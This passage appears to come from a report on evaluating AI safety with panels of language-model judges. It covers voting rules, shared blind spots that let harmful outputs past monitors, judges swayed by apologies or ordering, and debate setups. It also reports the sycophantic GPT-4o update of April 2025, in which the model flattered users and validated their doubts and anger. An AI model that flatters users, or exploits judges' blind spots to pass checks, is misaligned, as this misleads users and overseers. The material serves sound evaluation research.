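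At the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was seven to eight times cheaper because it used small models. Three judges as expensive as GPT-4 Turbo would have tripled the cost.

### Panels tested on safety

*Safer or Luckier?* tests panels directly on safety. It uses 576 prompts written by safety specialists and 2,303 pairs of responses to them. Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest cover other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Both people and judges chose the safer response in a pair or called a tie.

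Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then changed surface features that should not affect safety. They added an apology at the start, cited a made-up source, ended with an offer of further help, reworded the response to make it longer, or swapped the order of the two responses. In one case, the altered response opens with an apology and a refusal, then supplies the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory.

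In the first test, the judges compared each response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the version with an apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the version without an apology by 49 points.

The second, more realistic test compared responses from two different models and altered all the responses from one of them. Adding an apology shifted a model's win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29. Made-up sources lowered it by up to 8 points, while longer wording and offers of help made little difference. If one model apologises more often than another, a single judge could therefore report a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

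The researchers formed three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family, another the smaller ones, and the third, called "Strong", three models chosen for their robustness, their agreement with people or their opposing biases. The Strong panel was the most robust and was much less sensitive to surface features than individual judges, but apologies and order still affected it.

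| Member of the Strong panel | Preference for apology, identical responses | Shift from apology, different models | Shift towards first position, different models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |

Two of the three members strongly favoured apologies, and two favoured the response shown first. A majority vote can cancel one member's bias but preserves a bias that most members share. The result may also overstate the Strong panel's performance, since the researchers chose its members using results from the same data.

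The panels agreed with people on 70% to 71% of pairs, compared with 62% to 71% for individual judges. The panel of small models did better than any of its members, while the panel of large models only matched its best member. As in the question-answering tests, a panel was a good way to avoid relying on a poor judge but was little better than a good one. No judge or panel exceeded 60% agreement on self-harm.

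All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. The order effect disappears if a judge labels one output at a time, as in most release evaluations, but the apology effect may remain. A company could easily test for it by adding apologies to known harmful outputs and checking whether the panel still flags them.

*HeteroGuard* tests whether panel members need to be different models. Chen and colleagues compared all 20 possible three-model panels drawn from six small models with a panel of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Every panel labeled five models' responses to the same 5,000 prompts by majority vote. The figures for mixed panels are medians.

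| Model under test | Sensitivity, mixed | Sensitivity, copies | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

The mixed panels were never better on both measures. On the first three models, they raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer harmful outputs, and on the two Qwen models they did the reverse. The paper presents the GLM results as an improvement that doesn't come merely from flagging less, but sensitivity fell, which makes that hard to accept. The typical mixed panel also missed more than half of the harmful outputs from four of the five models. Those misses are judged against labels from Qwen3-235B, a larger language model that may share some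 of the panels' errors.

A panel therefore needs members that are diverse and can each detect the harm in question. A company also has to measure the panel's error rates, just as it would measure a single judge's.

### Choosing a voting rule

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of harmful outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses a harmful output when at least two judges miss it, which happens with probability

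3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If one flag is enough to label an output harmful, the panel misses a harmful output only when all three judges miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If all three must flag it, the panel catches 0.8³ = 51.2% of harmful outputs and misses the other 48.8%. The same reasoning gives the false alarm rates. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful.

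| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses among 50 | False alarms among 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| Any single flag | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |
| All three must flag | 48.8% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 1 |

Majority voting produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the single judge. Each of the other two rules reduces one error but increases the other, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Switching from "all three must flag" to a majority avoids 19.2 misses and adds about 26 false alarms, or 1.3 per miss avoided. Switching from a majority to "any single flag" avoids another 4.8 misses and adds about 231 false alarms, or 48 per miss avoided. A company that would accept more than 48 false alarms to avoid one miss should let any single flag count.

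That trade-off is easy to justify for the most dangerous hazards but hard to justify for mild ones, so a company can reasonably use different rules for different hazards within one evaluation. Avoiding each miss also adds more false alarms as harm becomes rarer. If only 1.4% of outputs were harmful, avoiding one more miss would add about 178 false alarms.

The choice of rule also depends on what happens to flagged outputs. With the "any single flag" rule, people would have to read about 307 of the 1,000 outputs, and they would see nearly all the harmful ones. If nobody read them, the measured failure rate would be 31% when the true rate was 5%. A majority vote would give 7.1%, which is much closer and easier to correct. A team can record every judge's vote and apply both rules, using any single flag to find failures and the majority vote to estimate how common they are.

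The word "unanimous" can describe opposite rules. MagicSchool's monitoring system required repeated runs to agree before a flag counted, which reduces false alarms. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) required every judge to agree before the panel *accepted* an output, so any single flag blocked it, which reduces misses. They prefer this rule when wrongly accepting an output is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

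Ullah and Serwadda tested the rule on 492 database queries written by six language models, running each query on ten databases to see whether it was correct. They formed every possible panel of judges from the same six models. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of two or three did somewhat better. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, because each extra judge might object. Performance also varied widely among panels of the same size, and those with weaker members often ranked near the bottom.

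### A veto for a minority

With a large panel, failing an output whenever any judge flags it can produce too many false alarms, while requiring a majority to flag it can miss too many bad outputs. A minority veto is a compromise that fails an output if a fixed number of judges, more than one but fewer than half, object to it.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue for this rule in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Language models wrote the feedback, human experts labelled it valid or invalid, and 14 language models then judged it. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That is far below the one-half that Condorcet's theorem requires, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four of the 14 judges could veto, the panel caught 30.9% of it and still accepted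 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The veto also gave better estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. Its largest error across six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were initially unusable, mostly because of formatting problems. Before the researchers repaired these missing votes, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto was much less sensitive to the missing votes.

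The panel's error is only 2.8 points, even though it misses 69% of invalid feedback, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the panel would reject 2.3% of all items rightly and 4.2% wrongly, for a measured failure rate of 6.5%. If only 2% were invalid, the measured rate would be 5%. The threshold of four suits this mix of outputs, and a much safer or much worse model would need a new one.

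Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using human labels, so the veto still needs human labels. They reduced the error further, to 1.2 points, by using human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. That method assumes that a judge's error rates are similar for every model it assesses, which was not true of the exam answers Fiedler studied.

### When one judge fails badly

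A judge can also fail completely. It may refuse to read harmful text, give everything the same verdict, or reply in a format that the software cannot parse. In the three-judge example, suppose one judge starts labeling everything safe, or everything harmful, while the other two continue as before. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate.

| Rule | All three working | One always says "safe" | One always says "harmful" |
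|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10.4% / 2.8% | 36% / 1% | 4% / 19% |
| Any single flag | 0.8% / 27.1% | 4% / 19% | 0% / 100% |
| All three must flag | 48.8% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% | 36% / 1% |

A majority vote gets worse but continues to work. Each of the other rules has one type of failure that makes it useless.

A single wrong score can also change the decision of a panel that averages its scores. Suppose judges rate harm from 0 to 10, and the panel flags outputs with a combined score of 6 or more. Two judges give 8 and 9, but the software cannot read the third judge's reply and records a 0. The mean is 5.7, so the panel passes the output. The median (the middle score) is 8, so a panel that used the median would flag it.

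*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses how bad scores affect the mean and the median. An error of size *e* in one of *N* scores moves the mean by *e*/*N*, however well the other judges agree. If *e* has no limit, neither does the damage to the mean, even with a large panel. The median stays within the range of the working judges' scores as long as those judges are a majority. Real harm scales are bounded, which limits the damage to the mean, but in a panel of three a single bad score can still move it by up to a third of the scale.

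Judges often give several scores to each output, and a broken judge may give a combination that is wrong even though each score looks plausible by itself. *ROPOLL* therefore combines the judges' sets of scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median, and when that score is a yes-or-no vote, it is the majority verdict.

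Acharya and colleagues tested this on ratings of answer quality, using 13 judges. The software failed to read 0.6% of the judges' replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and for the smallest judge the figure reached 33%. When the researchers replaced 30% of scores with random extremes, the geometric median of one panel of three small models had an error about 19% lower than the mean's. With no scores replaced, its error was at most 6.4% higher. Averaging is slightly better when the judges are only imprecise, and neither method is safe once two out of three judges are broken.

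The median is a sensible default for combining scores, but a team should also check directly for broken judges. An unreadable reply should lead to another run or to human review, and should never count as "safe". *HeteroGuard* counted malformed replies as safe, which avoids false alarms but can miss a harmful output because of a formatting problem.

### Judges that debate

In the panels described so far, judges vote without seeing each other's views, but in a debate they respond to each other before one of them decides. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 model configurations to 12 kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests.

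The system first screens out obvious refusals, then picks five safety issues relevant to the case and removes distracting text. A critic argues that the response is harmful, and a defender challenges the critic. After up to three rounds, a judge reads the exchange and gives a risk score. All three roles can use the same small model.

| Method | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 1,000 responses |
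|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.722 | $0.47 |
| GPT-4o, single judge | 0.759 | $0.90 |

Most of the gain came from the first round, and going beyond three rounds made the results slightly worse. More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because JailJudge, an earlier system with several agents, cost slightly more on the same model and reached only 0.555.

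Debate gives a model more chances to detect something in the text, but it doesn't add independent votes. If Qwen3-14B lacks the information that a chemical is dangerous, neither the critic nor the judge is likely to mention the danger. The defender's argument may also lead the judge to drop a correct flag. Kappa combines misses and false alarms, so these results don't show how often that happens.

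Debate's lower cost matters little for a release decision. At these mid-2025 prices, judging 12,000 responses would cost about $5 with debate and $11 with GPT-4o, which was more accurate. Debate is more useful for continuous monitoring, where the volume is much larger. Lin and colleagues recommend automated judges for sorting cases and comparing models, but not as a substitute for human oversight when the stakes are high.

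## Why can nine judges be worth only two?

The voting-rule calculations in the previous section assumed that judges make independent errors, which real judges rarely do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models overlap and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### The nine-judge study

The nine models, from seven developers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was textual inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The shop closed at noon" contradicts "The shop was open all afternoon".

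The task's reference labels are unusually good because 100 people had answered each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The study used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the task just described, while in AlphaNLI the judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. The judges also picked the better of two responses for 1,000 items from RewardBench.

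On MNLI, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on fewer than one item in 1,000, but this happened on 51. Kohli scored each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two judges' errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that they were always wrong on the same items. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

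Difficult items could cause some of this overlap, because even unrelated judges tend to fail on the hardest ones. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the overlap.

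### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. Suppose there are *k* judges, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The average of their errors then combines *k* variances with *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ²:

variance of the average = [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ²] / *k*² = σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

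For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies it to committees in general.

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes, *r* = 0 | Effective votes, *r* = 0.2 | Effective votes, *r* = 0.391 |
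|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| Upper limit | none | 5 | 2.56 |

As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*. At Kohli's correlation, a panel of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6 votes, whatever its size, and the last four of the nine judges add only about 0.2.

The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, whereas the real correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method that doesn't need this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16. Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the MNLI items. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on those 179 items, so contestable items don't explain the low figure. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same datasets would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

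### What the overlap costs

Kohli also simulated judges that kept their own error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The last column of the table shows how accurate such a panel would have been.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
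| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average member. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often outvoted better judges.

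Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges can also agree and be wrong, and in a release evaluation people are least likely to check a unanimous "safe". *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that three models classifying pupils' mistakes in mathematics tutoring agreed more with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the labels that humans had settled on (0.52 to 0.60).

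The usual remedies did little for Kohli's panel. Pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. A panel of seven, with only the best judge from each developer, was worth 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the full panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

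Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways to combine the same votes. One method uses human labels to identify accurate judges and gives them more weight. Another, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without labels. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and its independent counterpart. A third method chose weights to cancel correlated errors. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, so it was too unstable to rely on.

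### Three judges with a shared blind spot

The three-judge example from the previous section shows what correlated errors do to each voting rule. Each judge misses 20% of harmful outputs. Suppose now that half of those misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as a dangerous chemical that none of them recognises. All three then miss the same 10% of harmful outputs. To keep each judge at 20% overall, the miss rate *a* on the other 90% must satisfy

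0.1 + 0.9*a* = 0.2, so *a* = 1/9, or about 11%.

On that 90%, the judges err independently, so the earlier formulas apply with 1/9 in place of 20%. If any single flag counts, the panel's miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%.

For a majority vote, it is

0.1 + 0.9 × [3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³] = 13.1%.

| Voting rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
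| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Any single flag of three | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| All three must flag | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| Majority of nine | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Any single flag of nine | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

The blind spot weakens the "any single flag" rule most, because that rule depends on at least one judge catching what the others missed. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, switching from a majority rule to "any single flag" adds 48 false alarms per miss avoided when errors are independent, and about 156 with the blind spot, assuming false alarms are still independent. Adding judges can't bring the miss rate below 10% under any rule that passes an output when no judge flags it.

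The blind spot also makes a unanimous "safe" verdict weaker evidence. About one in 140 of the outputs that all three judges pass is harmful, compared with about one in 1,700 if their errors were independent.

The average correlation in this example is 0.44, which makes the three judges worth 1.6 votes. With the same pairwise correlations, all three could miss as few as 2.2% of harmful outputs or as many as 11.1%, the share that any two of them both miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together.

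Pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). Estimates based on the pairwise correlations were 2.1% to 2.3%. Joint failure also depended on the form of the question. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each correctly, but all the models failed on ten of them when they had to write their own answers.

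### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

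Pairs of models agreed more on their errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models become more similar across subjects as they become more capable. A company that replaces weak judges with strong ones should therefore expect fewer errors, but should not expect the remaining errors to be independent.

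Different brand names don't guarantee different models, either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Shared errors also distort judges' scores. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others using its own answers as the key, it overrated nearly every model less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. In a release evaluation, a panel won't correct an error that all its members share with the tested model.

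Some shared errors come from the way a team sets up its judges. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that searched company filings for financial limits in loan agreements. Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. In 16 of 220 filings where all four systems had found no limit, these models found one. The study traced the errors to rules that all four systems had inherited, such as which passages to select and which kinds of clause to look for. Safety judges given the same shortened transcript and incomplete policy could fail together in the same way, even if the models were very different.

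### What modelling the dependence can recover

If judges' errors are correlated, a better voting rule should discount agreement between judges that tend to err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed such a rule. An Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, describes many yes-or-no variables that influence one another in pairs. Here each variable *J*ⱼ is a judge's vote, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The model leads to the following score:

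log-odds that the output is harmful = *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *c*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ.

The weight *a*ⱼ is the evidence from judge *j*'s flag, and *c*ⱼₖ adjusts the total when judges *j* and *k* both flag. The rule labels the output harmful if the score is above zero. If two judges are linked in the same way on harmful and safe outputs, their *c*ⱼₖ is zero. If every *c*ⱼₖ is zero, the rule reduces to a weighted vote.

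Ignoring the dependence between judges can reverse a verdict. In one constructed example with three judges, a method that assumes independence assigns 97% probability to a label whose true probability is 4%, even though it uses the correct error rates for every judge.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The task closest to safety was deciding whether online comments were toxic. A simple majority vote was right on 69.5% of the comments and the full Ising model on 79.2%. The version without pair terms reached 78.0%, so most of the gain came from better weights and a better threshold. The method learned its parameters from unlabelled votes.

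This is a much larger gain than Kohli found with older methods, but the data and judges were different. The main results also don't include any single judge, so they don't show whether the method beats the best member of the panel. And since the method estimates the weights without human labels, a team would still need some labels to check that the result is right.

No such method can fix a blind spot that all the judges share. A rule that uses only the votes must give the same label to outputs with the same votes, so if all ten judges pass both a dangerous answer and a harmless one, the rule must either pass both or flag both. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that, when judges give scores, neither the scores nor the disagreement between them can identify an error that all the judges share. Finding that error requires outside information, such as human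 labels.

### How much of this applies to a safety panel?

Before a release, a company needs human labels to measure its judges' errors, and it can use some of them to find the best judge. Without labels, a team could not have known which judge to choose, since Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. For that team, the panel was a real improvement on picking a judge at random, because on MNLI it was right on 72.0% of items and the average judge on 67.5%. Kohli similarly describes the work of Verga and colleagues as a comparison of panels with the average judge.

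A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges (seven models with three sets of instructions each) to check whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour and weight. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 votes, yet no single judge beat the panel. That comparison favours the panel, because the panel's agreement was enough for the researchers to accept most of the reference labels without human review. A human check of 100 unanimous verdicts did not have this bias. The reviewer overturned none of them, which suggests that unanimous verdicts can be reliable when the answer is plainly in the text.

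On harder material, the results look more like Kohli's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli's tasks were textual inference and preference, so 2.18 votes is not an estimate for safety panels. Judgments of harm could be more correlated, because developers train their models on similar ideas of what is unsafe, or less correlated, because their policies differ. Yang and colleagues' tests of Chinese-language safety judges suggest a mixture: all seven judges missed most of the harmful outputs of one disguised type, while other misses were specific to particular judges. A panel would help with the misses specific to particular judges but not with the shared ones, and a single average correlation would hide this difference.

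### Lowering the correlation and measuring it

Giving the judges different evidence or different questions is more promising than rewording the same question, which Kohli's results suggest isn't enough. For an answer about chemistry, one judge could apply the company's policy, another could compare the answer with a list of dangerous compounds, and a third could list what the answer would enable a reader to do. For an agent, one judge could read the final report and another the activity log. The study of company filings supports this approach, since the errors it found came from inputs and rules that the systems shared. However, none of the studies here tested the approach on safety judges. Kohli also suggests specialist training and panels that mix people with models, but leaves open whether either would work.

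Diversity is not worth having at the price of much weaker judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two judges with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

If both judges miss 20% of harmful outputs and *r* is 0.36, they jointly miss 9.8%. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping *r* at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that lowering the correlation had a limited effect. They trained simple classifiers to judge from models' internal activations whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that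 share rose slightly. Chen likewise found that majority votes of three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three, but that a varied panel of similarly good models did better than repeated answers from the best one.

A team can use human-labelled outputs to measure how much the errors of its own judges overlap. Harmful and safe outputs need separate calculations, because judges may share misses without sharing false alarms. For each pair of judges, the team counts how many harmful outputs each one misses and how many both miss, then solves the formula above for *r*. If two judges each miss 20 of 100 harmful outputs and both miss the same 11, then *r* = (0.11 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.44. The team then uses the average *r* across all pairs to calculate the panel's effective number of votes.

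The team should also count the harmful outputs that every judge misses, since the correlation doesn't give that number. Reading those outputs may show what they have in common, such as a subject, a language or a rule missing from the policy.

Kohli's estimate settled down after 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made roughly 65 to 100 errors. A judge that misses 10% of harmful outputs would have to review 650 to 1,000 harmful outputs to make as many errors, and the estimate will be rough with fewer. Kohli also advises caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of judges, but this test becomes stricter as the panel grows. Three judges pass it with any correlation below 0.5, while nine need a correlation below 0.125.

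Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no human labels. They give each judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example "this response gives usable instructions" and "this response gives no usable instructions". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests on models' ordinary answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after adjustment for a tendency to say yes. It can't detect an error when judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count of detected errors doesn't show that a panel is free of blind spots.

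Finally, the team should compare the panel with each of its members on labelled outputs that were not used to choose them, because the lead of the judge that scores highest of nine on one sample is probably partly due to luck.

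## When should human review remain the default, and how reliable is it?

Judges can miss the same problems, so people have to read at least some of the outputs. Often they read only a small sample to check the judges, but when human review is the default, people's labels determine the result. A judge can still flag an output but can't clear it by labelling it safe. One evaluation can use both arrangements. For example, people might read every answer about nerve agents while judges label the answers about copyright.

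### When people should do the labelling

Human review should most clearly remain the default when the potential harm is irreversible. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well commercial models resist requests for help with chemical and biological harm, and how usable their answers are when they comply. Three specialists and a judge scored a sample of the outputs. The specialists' intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs, was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm. The judge ranked the outputs in a broadly similar order, but scored them 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale. A model could pass a release threshold on the judge's resistance score but fail it on the specialists' scores. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge only to rank models.

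Before handing such work to a judge, a company would need to show that the judge's absolute scores match the specialists' and that its miss rate is very low. Showing a miss rate under 1% takes about 300 usable answers about nerve agents, which few companies will have.

People should also label any kind of output on which nobody has tested the judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and judges rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. With GPT-4o as the judge, Krippendorff's alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. A team that had checked the judge only on GPT-4o would have trusted it too much on Gemini 3. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and trained annotators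 on 3,864 items, but GLM-5 had produced all the responses, and the paper limits its claim accordingly. The judge can take over once it does well on human-labelled outputs from the model about to ship, in each language and format.

Some other harms can be recognised only by readers with the right training. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians had listed it in advance for that question, while the ways to give bad medical advice are endless. For a question about a child's fever, the list might include aspirin but not a tenfold overdose of paracetamol. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes most of the steps in a sensible approach to automating review. The researchers worked with psychologists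 and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users with psychosis, checked that people applied them consistently, built a set of consensus labels and tested judges against it. A single judge did slightly better than a panel. However, the researchers leave using specialists as raters to future work. Specialists would also have to look for dangers outside the criteria, and the judge would have to catch those too.

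Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and rated 332 of the responses 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A judge would apply one of these standards or a mixture, and people might not notice that there had been a choice. Human review exposes the disagreement so that whoever is in charge of the policy can settle it. Judges can take over once the written policy answers the question, trained reviewers mostly agree when they apply it, and the judge's verdicts change when the policy does. Most of the judges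 that Alloula and colleagues tested would struggle to meet the last requirement.

Disputed labels matter most when a result is close to the release limit. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, pairs of annotators labelled 525 responses and disagreed on 143. The harm rate was 17.5% among the responses they agreed on, and 23.6% overall after another rater settled the disputes. If the limit were 20%, a model would pass on the first figure and fail on the second. The overall rate would be 13% if every disputed response counted as safe, and 40% if every one counted as harmful. Judges can do the labelling if the result, once corrected for their errors, stays on the same side of the limit no matter how the disputes are settled.

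Finally, people should label the outputs of any model that may have learned in training to score well with the judge. A different judge can replace the human reviewers if it wasn't used in that training and catches as much harm in the finished model's outputs as it did in earlier tests. Training can also make human approval unreliable, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

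On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

OpenAI ran automated tests of new model versions on fixed sets of questions, along with safety evaluations that could block a launch but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Internal experts also spent time talking to each model, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'.

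The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI considered whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and decided to launch.

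The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI was testing the model partly on something it had trained the model to obtain. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and its A/B tests also used such ratings. OpenAI believes the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

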